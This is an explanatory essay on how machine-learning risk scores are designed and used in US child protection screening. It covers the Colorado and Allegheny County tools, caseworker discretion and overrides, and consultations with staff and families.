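# Caseworker Discretion and the Design of Machine-Learning Risk Scores in Child Welfare

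## Who decides in child protection and what a risk score adds

Child protection agencies receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, put the American total at four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. No agency can visit every family. Several agencies have given their staff a risk score since 2016, when Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using one. The score, usually a number from 1 to 20, comes from a statistical model and summarizes existing government records about a family. Staff often worry that the score will replace their judgment, and designers have mostly responded by leaving the final decision to them. Whether this arrangement benefits children and families depends a good deal on what staff know that the score leaves out.

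### One referral, from the call to the court

A referral is a report to a child protection agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. For example, a kindergarten teacher might phone the county hotline about a five-year-old who has come to school hungry and unwashed for two weeks. The teacher has little choice about calling, because the law requires school employees, police and medical professionals to report any suspicion. These mandated reporters make about three-quarters of the referrals in the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a risk score.

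*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next, for a large county in the western United States. (Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Colorado tools.) A call screener writes down the teacher's story. Call screeners are caseworkers in the broad sense, which covers any front-line child welfare employee. The screener has little discretion, but how they use it matters because everyone who handles the referral afterwards works from that record. A hotline supervisor then sorts the calls. A call about an infant locked in a car goes straight to the caseworker on duty or the police, and a call that alleges no abuse or neglect goes no further. The supervisor and a colleague also decide the roughly one in four calls that fall outside the state's criteria for a team discussion. The five-year-old,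 being under six, meets those criteria.

Screening is the decision to investigate a referral (screen in) or take no further action on it (screen out). In this county, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers decide together as a screening team, which Colorado calls a RED team (for "review, evaluate, direct"). They have an hour for as many as four referrals. They review the caller's account, earlier referrals and court records, then screen the family out, send it to an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. State rules limit some of these choices. For example, an allegation of sexual abuse must go to a formal investigation. The rules prescribe very little for a hungry five-year-old, so the team's discretion in that case is about as wide as it gets anywhere in the process.

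Counties screen referrals differently. In the trial county, teams of about five people discuss referrals until they agree unanimously, and they screen in about 30 percent. Most families whose referrals are screened out hear nothing, and many never learn that anyone called. In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, the team's supervisor approves each decision, and a second supervisor reviews any decision to screen out a child under six (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). In both Colorado counties, staff see the score only during screening.

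If the team screens the child in, an investigator visits the home, talks to the people involved and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. On the formal track, the investigator must find the allegation founded or unfounded, and a founded one usually puts the adult on a state registry that can bar them from certain jobs. The investigator can recommend voluntary or mandatory services and, in extreme cases, removal from the home. The agency doesn't make the most serious decisions alone, since removal, foster care and the ending of parental rights mostly go through the courts. After a removal, a different caseworker becomes responsible for the child in care. Few referrals get that far, and about two percent of the children in the Colorado trial left home while it ran.

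### Discretion and professional autonomy

Discretion is the power to choose among permitted actions in a particular case. It is one part of professional autonomy, which is the wider freedom of a trained worker to decide how to do the job. An agency can reduce autonomy without reducing discretion. For example, if managers order every team to open the score at a fixed point in the meeting and write it in the notes, the team may still screen any referral in or out, but it no longer runs its own discussion. Telling staff that the score is "only advisory" does not address complaints about this loss of autonomy.

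The classic account of why front-line workers hold so much discretion is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Their work involves situations too complicated for written instructions, and the public wants them to respond to each person with compassion as well as impartiality. Adding rules does not remove the need for discretion. Welfare regulations had grown so long, and changed so often, that workers had to choose which ones to apply. The argument for discretion in child protection is similar. People writing rules cannot anticipate every relevant change in a household, such as a grandmother who moved in last month and now cooks every night, or a new boyfriend with a conviction for assault.

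Lipsky supports the other side equally well. Workers with too many cases and too little time develop shortcuts, and at worst "they give in to favoritism, stereotyping, and routinizing". A team with fifteen minutes per family could plausibly do all three. Haim and Vaithianathan add that officials in many fields differ from one another, and from their own earlier decisions, in ways the cases don't explain, so a family's treatment can depend on who was in the meeting. The Colorado figures give some reason to suspect such inconsistency. Douglas County historically screened out 30 to 40 percent of referrals, while the trial county screens out about 70 percent. Douglas families are on the whole at lower risk than others around Denver, so more dangerous homes are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the figures come from different years, and staffing and local policy probably account for part of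 the difference.

Lipsky also observed that front-line workers try to keep and enlarge their discretion and tend to regard managers' attempts to limit it as illegitimate. A caseworker who objects to a score may therefore be reporting a real gap in it, defending their own discretion, or quite possibly both.

### Expert judgment and formulas

The argument dates back to at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical judgment, in which an expert weighs a case informally, with actuarial prediction, in which a fixed rule turns past rates into a forecast. He concluded that the rule would do at least as well. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reviews the evidence since then. In one meta-analysis of 136 predictions, mechanical rules beat the experts by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of comparisons, the two were about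 level in 48 percent, and the experts clearly won in fewer than 6 percent. A second meta-analysis, of 48 predictions, found much the same. Meehl recognized that an expert may know a decisive fact that the rule leaves out. A table might give a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg will put the chance near zero. Recht replies that the comparison counts only averages. If the future resembles the past and only the average matters, a rule fitted to past rates is close to the best possible one almost by definition, even if the expert spots many such exceptions. He does not conclude that formulas should make every decision, and he lists eroded expertise and the loss of discretionary judgment among the drawbacks.

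Meehl attached conditions to his claim, and screening meets only some of them. The screening decision has a short list of outcomes, as he required. But he also required that the expert and the formula use the same information, and the Colorado models don't use what the teacher told the screening team. The meta-analyses are good evidence that staff should not trust their own weighing of a family's history over a formula's, but they cannot show that a team should defer to a score that leaves out much of what the team knows.

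Agencies used formulas to score risk for decades before they used machine learning. In a structured assessment, a worker fills in a fixed list of items, and the points add up to a risk level. The most common system, Structured Decision-Making, uses the same weights across many states and counties, and these are typically not checked against local data. Its result also depends on how the worker interprets the family's situation. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 publications on algorithms in American child welfare and found that 28 of them predicted future maltreatment. They also found a long-running dispute over whether such tools should ever override the caseworker who knows the child.

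### How a model turns records into a score

A predictive risk model is a statistical model trained on past agency records to estimate the chance of a later event, usually removal of the child from home. The inputs are already in the state's databases, so staff do not fill in a questionnaire. For Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues assembled 221,519 records from 2015 and 2016, each for a child on a referral in the Denver area or neighbouring Larimer County. They removed the variables on race, which left 460 predictors. Of these, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits, 155 describe its history with child welfare and juvenile justice, and 51 describe the age and sex of the people involved. In the trial county's similar model, most of the predictive power comes from past contact with child protection.

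The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years of the referral. The designers chose removal as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. But removal is still a decision by officials, so a model trained on it will reproduce whatever past staff and judges treated as grounds for removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore checked the scores against deaths and near-deaths. Children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to suffer such an incident later. For Black children the ratio was only 1.4, but the numbers were so small that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.9.

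The Colorado models use logistic regression, which gives each predictor *x* a weight *b* and adds the results up to the logarithm of the odds of removal:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

With hundreds of predictors, an ordinary regression will fit chance patterns in the training data that do not recur. The LASSO version reduces this problem by choosing the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₆₀|), where λ is a constant that the designers set by trial. A predictor that does not improve the fit by more than its weight adds to the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out, and the remaining weights shrink. XGBoost, a more complex method, ranked children somewhat better in test data from the whole Denver area, but the designers stayed with LASSO because it was easier to run and interpret.

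In the last step, the designers converted probabilities to scores. They ranked the children in the research data by predicted risk and divided the ranking into twenty equal bins, so that the lowest 5 percent score 1 and the highest 5 percent score 20. They set the bins using data for the whole Denver area, which is why Douglas County, with its lower-risk families, has more low scores than high ones. Each child on a referral gets a score, and the highest is used as the referral's score.

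In the trial county, the score's bins are equal, but the last five steps add more than twice as much risk as the first fourteen. A score of 1 corresponds to a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 to 14 percent, and a score of 20 to 48 percent. The screen displayed the percentage in a corner, but the teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 number.

Grimon and Mills report the model's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76. This means that in a random pair of children, one later removed and one not, the model would give the removed child the higher risk 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model could have a high AUC even if all its percentages were too high.

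Neither county's model uses the current allegation as an input. In the trial county, the text of new referrals never reaches the state servers that run the model. The Douglas County model has 26 predictors drawn from the new referral, but they cover matters such as how many children and adults it names and in what roles. Neither model can distinguish a call about a messy kitchen from a call about a broken arm. Trainers in Douglas County explained this to staff, and the county had staff try the score in mock meetings before the launch. This was a form of stakeholder engagement, the organised consultation of the people who will use a tool or be affected by it.

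### When it is right to go against the score

A default is the action that follows from a score unless someone with authority changes it. An override is a decision that departs from the default or from the recommendation attached to the score. Neither Colorado county set a default, so "override" there loosely means screening out a high-scoring referral or screening in a low-scoring one. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider a default under which every referral in the top two risk categories is screened in unless the team decides otherwise and gives its reasons.

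A little arithmetic shows when it makes sense to depart from the score. Dividing the model's probability by one minus itself gives the odds of removal. Those odds are then multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this kind of allegation is among children who are later removed than among children who are not. The probabilities below come from the trial county, but the likelihood ratios are invented.

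| Score | Risk from history | Odds | Allegation, with invented ratio | New odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14% | 0.163 | Barely amounts to neglect: 1/4 | 0.041 | about 4% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | Clear account of sexual abuse: 50 | 0.25 | about 20% |

The child who scored 1 now has a higher risk of removal than the child who scored 15. A team that screened out the 15 and screened in the 1 would have been right to go against the score both times, at least about the risk of removal. Staff training in the trial county used similar cases. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. A long history cannot justify an investigation when the new call does not describe abuse or neglect in the legal sense.

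The multiplication assumes that, among children with the same eventual outcome, the allegation is independent of the history behind the score, which is often untrue. A fifth call about the same dirty kitchen adds little because the score already reflects the first four, and treating the call as new evidence would count the same information twice. A team would also need very reassuring information from a single phone call to set aside a very high score. To bring a child with a score of 20 down to the same 4 percent, the allegation would need a ratio of about 1/22.

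Caseworkers can have reasons to depart from a score that are unrelated to the level of risk. An investigation is worth making if it will change something, and a repeat investigation may not. In the trial county, 30 percent of the highest-scoring children had already been investigated in the previous year.

Past decisions in Douglas County suggest that staff were not always responding to information of this quality. Before the tool existed, teams and supervisors screened in 46 percent of the children whom the model later scored at 1, and only 0.3 percent of those children entered care within two years. If most of them had come with allegations as strong as the invented 50, the figure would have been nearer 20 percent. At the other end, staff screened out over 40 percent of the children with a score of 20, and 27 percent of those were later referred again and placed in care. Neither number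 proves that a particular decision was wrong. The law will have required some of the low-score investigations, and some may have got help to a family early enough to prevent a removal.

### Trust, adherence and two ways to go wrong

Trust in a score is an attitude, while adherence is how often decisions match the score's recommendations, whatever the reason. A caseworker who thinks the model is poor may still make the decisions it recommends because her own reading of the families leads her to them, and one who thinks highly of it may depart from it because the law leaves no choice. Even a score that nobody looks at has an adherence rate. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 25 percent of referrals, and a team that never opens it investigates 30 percent for reasons unrelated to the score. The team's decisions would match a recommendation to investigate in 7.5 percent of referrals and a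 recommendation not to investigate in 52.5 percent, so adherence would be 60 percent even though the score had no influence.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it against other available information. In the table, an example would be a team that screens in the child with a score of 15 because 15 looks high, without considering how weak the allegation is. Before the launch, Douglas County staff raised the concern that a team shown a high score at the start would screen in the child without further thought. Haim and Vaithianathan expect less automation bias in their county because a group discusses every referral, a safeguard that a call screener deciding alone would not have.

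Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a statistical forecast even where it is more accurate than one's own judgment, often after seeing it fail. In the trial county, just over half of the children with the highest possible score are still at home two years later, so any experienced team will remember a family that scored 20 and turned out fine. Such cases are expected even when the forecast, a 48 percent chance of removal, is correct. If the team screens out the next referral that scores 20 because of that memory, with nothing in the new allegation to lower the risk, the decision will look the same in the agency's records as a well-founded override.

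## How caseworkers are asked about losing discretion

In *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) recommend that agencies ask caseworkers about their concerns before building a risk model, while the answers can still change the plan. One worry they expect is that the model will undermine caseworkers' autonomy and discretion in deciding how to support the children they are responsible for. The article is a planning guide, and this worry is the authors' guess at what caseworkers might say. The example they build around it is illustrative and not based on data from caseworkers.

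### Three phases and a list of 100 children

Chor and colleagues divide a project into three phases. In the first, the agency chooses a decision to improve and checks that it has suitable data. It consults the staff who make the decision, their supervisors and leaders, its technical experts and, "most importantly", children and families. Advocacy groups can help parents ask, for example, when the agency would use a score against them. In the second, developers build and compare models. Caseworkers and programme staff check whether the results make sense, and the people consulted help decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness or for a model that is easier to explain. Families mainly receive explanations at this stage. In the third, the agency tries the model out, trains staff and monitors the results, and caseworkers, technical staff and families report problems.

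Caseworkers should be able to criticise the model "without repercussions", but the framework mentions this protection only in the third phase. They need it at least as much in the first phase, when the worry about discretion comes up and a caseworker may have to tell a manager who already wants the tool that she would rather not have it.

In the example, an imaginary agency runs a support programme, similar to one in Illinois, to prevent foster children from having to move from one foster home to another. Caseworkers can refer 100 children a month to the programme, but they are busy, and their choices can be inconsistent or even arbitrary. On the first day of each month, a model would rank every child in a foster home by the chance of at least one move in the next six months, and caseworkers would receive the top 100 names. Developers would judge accuracy mainly by precision in that group,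 which is the share of the 100 who would have moved without the programme. The AUC is a poor guide here because the agency can act only on the top of the ranking.

Concern about caseworkers losing discretion could change this design in at least four places. The middle column of the table gives what Chor and colleagues propose, and the right-hand column gives inferences that go beyond their proposal.

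| Design choice | Proposal in the article | What the worry could add |
|---|---|---|
| List or score | A list of 100 names, with risk scores | Scores for every child, so that caseworkers can see who just missed the list |
| Reasons | The factors behind each child's risk, to help caseworkers judge whether the programme fits and when to override | A way for caseworkers to correct an outdated record |
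| Children not on the list | Caseworkers remain responsible for the decision to refer | Places kept for children whom caseworkers choose |
| Overrides | The agency studies how, when and why caseworkers depart from the model | A rule that keeps those reasons out of staff appraisals |

The reserved places probably matter most, because the list and the programme are the same size. If caseworkers refer everyone on the list, the programme has no room for the child in 101st place, even if a caseworker is worried about him and refers him. Suppose the agency shortened the list to 80 and kept 20 places for caseworkers to fill. If half of the children ranked 81 to 100 would have moved without help, the change would reach more children who would otherwise have moved only if that were true of more than ten of the 20 the caseworkers chose. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to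 get because the programme is supposed to prevent the moves the agency would need to count. To estimate them, the agency would need to compare similar children who did not get a place.

Caseworkers would also have good reasons to pass over some of the children on the list. The model counts any move, so it treats a child who is about to leave a foster home to live with her grandmother the same as one whose placement is breaking down. Chor and colleagues raise the more serious case of a child who needs to leave a harmful foster home. A caseworker who visits the home may know this well before it appears in the records.

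Recording overrides could protect discretion or reduce it. Chor and colleagues tell agencies to check whether staff feel pressured to refer too many children or too few. But they also want caseworkers who fail to refer children with high needs to be corrected, possibly through further training. If the agency measures need by the list, it will treat any decision not to refer a listed child as the caseworker's mistake. Staff who expect a training session after each override will probably override less often, even when they have good reason to.

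### What real consultations have found

Consultations have mostly turned up worries about the agency itself. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. The organisers wanted to see whether the community could help write guidelines for the "trusted use" of algorithms, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*. They asked participants to react to scenarios about specific design choices. Much of the discomfort with algorithms came from general distrust of the existing system. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) adds, in its summary of the study, that participants disliked decisions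 based on families' deficits. Brown and colleagues proposed greater transparency and better communication to reduce the discomfort. Those remedies could help parents who misunderstand the model, but they offer much less to parents who understand it and distrust the agency that will use it.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, four to seven at a time. Fourteen were parents whom an agency had investigated or otherwise affected, and 20 worked for an agency or had training in child social work, with some people in both groups. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work. Participants then spent an hour discussing what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the pros and cons of the models,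 and how workers and interventions should look in an ideal system. In the last 20 minutes, they wrote down ideas for changing the models or the system.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current models would improve outcomes, 19 disagreed, eight were neutral and five agreed. Many participants feared that the models would bring more poor, Black and Latino families under surveillance without giving them more help. A few thought a model could reduce individual caseworkers' bias while larger reforms were under way. Answers changed little between the start and the end of the workshops, so the presentation and discussion probably did not create the opposition. However, the researchers recruited through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, and they acknowledge that critics of the system may have been more willing to join.

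In these workshops, the closest caseworkers came to worrying about lost discretion was fearing blame. One imagined a child dying after she had gone against a tool's recommendation, and her superiors pointing out that the tool had identified what the family needed. A caseworker with this fear is still allowed to override the tool but has a strong reason not to. A written promise about how the agency will review such deaths might reduce the fear, but calling the score advisory does not.

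In England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care commissioned a review of whether councils could use machine learning ethically. *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) drew on existing literature and two meetings. The first was a roundtable in July 2019, attended by 31 people from government, councils, universities, charities and companies. Some asked whether councils were turning to models because austerity had left them short of money and staff. Others warned that public servants did not understand the models' limits well enough. The second was a workshop in December, which the Family Rights Group helped to run. There, ten family members with experience of children's social care revised draft recommendations based on the literature and the roundtable. The review's list of attendees does not identify front-line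 social workers separately, so the review is a weak guide to their views on discretion.

More recent evidence comes from *Emerging Insights*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build a risk model for Los Angeles County, said the developers had more than two dozen meetings with people in the community and also met workers and their union. She credited these meetings for the model's acceptance and said staff in the three pilot offices went on to explain it to colleagues elsewhere. When describing the meetings, she gave no example of a change that workers or the union had won, so her account shows that staff came to support the model but not how much they influenced it.

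Another speaker, the computer scientist Shion Guha, has worked with Wisconsin's child welfare department for about a decade. He said social workers become "extremely annoyed" when they feel that someone has taken away their power to decide. This is the most direct support for the worry Chor and colleagues describe, although it is one researcher's summary of many conversations. Joanna Redden, who studies cancelled government algorithms, reported a different complaint from social workers whom one British council consulted about a model. They said the model did not help them identify what would build on a family's strengths.

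### How the question shapes the concern

Caseworkers may not mention a tool unless someone names it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports on interviews with caseworkers who used several structured assessments at work. They knew the assessments well but did not think of them as algorithms until the interviewer prompted them. When the interviewer brought up one called CANS, which rates a child's needs and strengths, all of them recognised it as an algorithm that mattered to decisions, and they began to share other doubts. A survey that asked only about "algorithms" could have missed these concerns. The prompt may also have made the concerns sound more pressing than they were in daily work.

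Wording affects parents' answers too. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) describes a scenario from the earlier workshops in which an agency offers home visits to young mothers. Participants approved of the offer, but they considered it a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child to care, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An organiser who asked only about the visits would have recorded support for a programme that participants rejected once they heard how the agency would choose the mothers.

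Some questions rule out certain answers. In the workshop behind *A System of Care, Not Control* (2026), ten guardians ad litem, who represent children's interests in court, proposed ways to keep young people in the child welfare system safe online. The organisers told them to ignore current limits on technology and institutions, but asked for "technology-based solutions". Stapleton and colleagues left the technology out of two of their three questions, and participants suggested smaller caseloads, better training, new reporting laws and money for families. But very open discussions can be hard to use. *Co-Designing with Multiple Stakeholders and Datasets* (2025) described a workshop on youth deviance in Turin, where 22 people, including social workers and police officers, identified short-term political thinking as the most pressing problem, but the workshop itself produced no recommendations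 that anyone could act on.

Few caseworkers would say no if asked whether they want to keep their discretion, so the question is unlikely to reveal much. An agency would probably learn more by showing them a trial list of 100 children from past records and asking which children they would pass over or add, and why. Chor and colleagues already suggest that caseworkers review the children a model scores as highest risk to see whether the model makes sense. The same exercise could show where caseworkers know something that is missing from the model and where they just dislike being second-guessed.

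### Who convenes the meeting and who can say no

The consultations differ most in how much participants could put in question.

| Consultation | Who convened it | When | Could participants reject the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Researchers working with an agency | While the agency was developing a model | The organisers did not ask, according to Stapleton and colleagues |
| Leslie and colleagues | Research institutes, for a centre that advises on social care | After some councils had tried models | The review asked whether councils should use models at all |
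| Stapleton and colleagues | Researchers independent of any agency | After several states had models in use | Yes |
| Los Angeles, as described by CELCIS | Developers working with the county | Before the pilot | Putnam-Hornstein did not mention it |

Chouldechova was an author of both American workshop studies, so the researchers' attitudes to risk models don't fully explain why the studies differ. Several of her co-authors on the earlier study build such models, while the later study concludes that agencies should not use them. But the organisers also asked different questions. People who can only choose between versions of a tool will express opposition as discomfort, which the organisers may then try to relieve.

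Even when a report considers rejecting a tool, its recommendations may assume the tool will be used. Leslie and colleagues begin by asking "Should we be doing this?" and treat austerity, poverty and discrimination as possible reasons not to. Yet the first of their eight recommendations is that national government should mandate the responsible design and use of these models. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) offers a simple way to record a refusal. Groups rated proposed police uses of AI as green, amber or red, where red meant the risk was unacceptable and the police should not deploy the tool. Participants could also comment anonymously afterwards. A child welfare agency could easily copy both features.

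Whether staff can speak freely depends partly on who else is present. Stapleton and colleagues held two workshops for parents only, to reduce conflict and power imbalances, and kept all participants anonymous, in part because agencies might retaliate against workers. They did not similarly separate front-line staff from managers, and one workshop included a caseworker, a field director and a project manager. Because the researchers recruited across the country, a caseworker was less likely to face her own boss than in a meeting held by her agency. Union meetings, such as those in Los Angeles, let staff raise an objection without any one of them having to take individual responsibility for it.

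Stapleton and colleagues admit that working independently of agencies had a drawback. Their participants could question everything, but no agency had any reason to act on the answers. Researchers who work with an agency may have more influence, though usually over a tool that the agency has already chosen or has to use. Stapleton and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation (1969), which ranks consultation by how much power it gives the public. On the lower rungs, officials listen to people but still make the decision themselves.

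Chor and colleagues' framework shows how easily consultation can be used to win acceptance. They tell agencies to secure "buy-in" at every level and to consider staff buy-in when choosing a pilot site. This makes practical sense, because a pilot in a hostile office may fail for reasons unrelated to the model. But results from a willing office will probably overstate how well the tool works with reluctant staff, who are the most likely to have raised concerns about losing discretion.

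### When discretion is the complaint

Some parents and advocates think caseworkers already have too much discretion. In the survey by Stapleton and colleagues, 26 people said they did not trust child protection services to make unbiased decisions, and only one said she did. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. A parent in her position cannot use the right to override a score to protect herself, because only the caseworker has that right, and he can use it to investigate a low-scoring family as well as to leave a high-scoring one alone.

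Seven participants in Stapleton and colleagues' study said that the models would not remove workers' biases because workers would still have discretion. They were three caseworkers, a manager, an administrator, a doctoral student and a private agency director who had been in foster care. All seven were also among those who criticised structured assessments for built-in bias or said that staff manipulate them to get the result they want. One caseworker was trained to override an assessment when a family had strengths that reduced the risk. In practice, he said, he overrode it "all the time" to turn a ten-day response into an immediate one.

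Advocates' objections go beyond individual caseworkers. *The Devil is in the Details*, a critique of Allegheny County's risk model, explains that some writers now use the term "family regulation system" because, they argue, the system often responds to poverty with punishment and disproportionately harms poor families and families of colour. Children's Rights' *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System* describes the new tools as the latest step in a decades-long effort to standardise agencies' decisions. Georgetown Law's *Data and Automation in Child Welfare* objects that agencies deploy them with little or no evidence, public accountability or ethical safeguards. These critics object to the agency's power over families and are not asking for a model to replace the caseworker, which would not reduce that power.

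There is also a strong argument against removing discretion to get rid of bias, which is that a model reproduces the decisions in its training records, so giving it the final say would turn past errors into rules. Chor and colleagues give the example of a closely policed neighbourhood, which may produce more hotline calls and investigations even if its children suffer no more abuse than children elsewhere. Leslie and colleagues add that public authorities hold far more data on poor families, and that a model's recommendations become part of the records that train later models. Leaving race out of the model would not solve the problem, because poverty and past contact with the agency can act as proxies for race. A caseworker with discretion can at least disregard a history that consists of four malicious calls from a former partner.

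This reply shows the danger of giving the model the final say, but it doesn't show that caseworkers correct the records. Earlier caseworkers helped to create those records, and a colleague who shares their prejudices will tend to repeat their mistakes. Discretion reduces bias only if overrides counteract the errors in the data more than they add to them, and workshops cannot measure whether they do. One participant did not want to hand the whole decision to a tool, but wondered whether letting a caseworker override it was "a form of bias in itself".

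Participants suggested ways to limit caseworkers' discretion without giving it to a model, such as deciding in diverse teams, supervising inexperienced staff more closely and using data to evaluate caseworkers as well as families. An agency could also let a caseworker leave a high-scoring family alone on her own authority but require a second opinion before she investigates a low-scoring one. Many parents would probably welcome that rule, but it could be dangerous for a child with no history and a serious new allegation. Children had little voice in these discussions, because Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and their participants included only one former foster youth and one adoptee.

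## Design features that leave the decision with staff

Allegheny County requires a second opinion on some decisions that go against a risk score, mainly when a call screener does not want a high-scoring family investigated. The county's Allegheny Family Screening Tool was the first score of its kind in child protection, and members of the same team later built the Colorado scores. All of these agencies promise that staff will decide. They keep that promise in different ways, and some designs leave more of the decision to a supervisor than to the person who took the call.

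### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, including physical and sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up about 80 percent of referrals and mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Staff use the score only for these referrals, which would include the teacher's call about the hungry five-year-old.

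*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes how call screeners use the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built under contract to the county. The screener reviews the allegation, looks up the family in the county's data warehouse and then runs the tool. For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years. It uses past referrals, court and jail records, contact with other county services and the child's birth record. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. Screeners could also look up these records before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not tell whether they had read them.

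The score and the children's ages determine what the screener sees. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) gives the rules that took effect in October 2019.

| Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child aged 16 or under | "High-risk protocol" and no number | Investigate |
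| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" and no number | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | The number and a band: low (1–9), medium (10–14) or high (15–20) | None |

If the five-year-old's family scored 12, the screener would see the score and decide without a default, because the child is under seven. An eight-year-old with no siblings and the same score would come under the low-risk protocol. In the year after the rules changed, about 25 percent of children on eligible referrals came under the high-risk protocol and 9 percent under the low-risk one, so a default to investigate was much more common than a default against it.

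Under the protocols, screeners don't see the numeric score, so they can't tell whether a high-risk family scored 18 or 20. In the Colorado trial county, the chance of removal more than triples between scores of 15 and 20. If it rises similarly steeply in Allegheny, the number would help a screener decide whether to argue for an override.

Intake supervisors can override either default and regularly do, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2024 summary of research on these models. Alex Jutca, who leads analytics at the department, gave two examples of good overrides in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*. In one, a teenager heading for juvenile probation may be at high risk of a bad outcome although nobody suspects maltreatment at home. In the other, a family with little history faces a serious allegation, as in the Colorado training.

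Accounts differ on who can set aside the low-risk protocol. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, like the department, write that a supervisor can override either protocol. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that a screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk referral but not to screen in a low-risk one. If they are right, the county makes it harder to leave a family alone than to investigate it, the opposite of what many parents would want. The rule makes sense for an agency that fears missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit. Supervisors already reviewed screeners' recommendations before the tool existed, so the main change is that someone must now justify screening out a high-risk referral.

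After a family is screened in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This rule keeps the score from influencing the investigator's judgment and the removals that developers will use to train later versions. Screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they have little chance to talk. The separation may not always have been so clear. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince record that in 2018 the county gave the score to its field screening unit, whose staff go out on some referrals involving young children. They also describe a "one caseworker" model from 2016, under which the worker who screened in a referral also investigated it, and so presumably knew the score.

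The first version of the county's tool, launched in August 2016, used one model to predict removal and another to predict whether a screened-out child would be referred again. Screeners saw the highest score from either model. In an example from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), two siblings scored 12 and 7 for removal and 15 and 11 for another referral, so the screener saw 15. The county later dropped the second model because a high score on it could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The second version, in November 2018, introduced the LASSO method and the two protocols. Version 3 followed in July 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still called it the most recent in April 2024. At the end of October 2026, the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page described the tool as in use but did not name a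 version. It described the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years", which is less precise than what the published versions predict.

### Which decision to score, and in what form

Agencies with these tools have mostly confined them to screening. A wrong screening decision can send an investigator to a family that doesn't need one, or leave a child in danger, but it cannot by itself remove a child from home. Confining the tools to screening keeps them from influencing the more serious decisions that follow, but it also means staff get no help from them with those decisions. Even in screening, the scores don't inform every decision. Douglas County's score depends on a state system that matches new referrals to old records overnight, so staff cannot use it for urgent calls. In Allegheny, other policies have reduced the number of decisions the score can influence. Since July 2019,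 the county has investigated nearly every new referral about a family that already has an open case or investigation, whatever the score.

What the model should predict also depends on which decision it supports. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), by researchers who had interviewed and observed Allegheny's staff, notes that screeners are concerned with short-term safety, while the model predicts outcomes much further ahead. A screener who departs from the score for this reason may not doubt its accuracy, and a better forecast of removal would not change her mind. As one remedy, the department is considering showing several scores, each for a different outcome.

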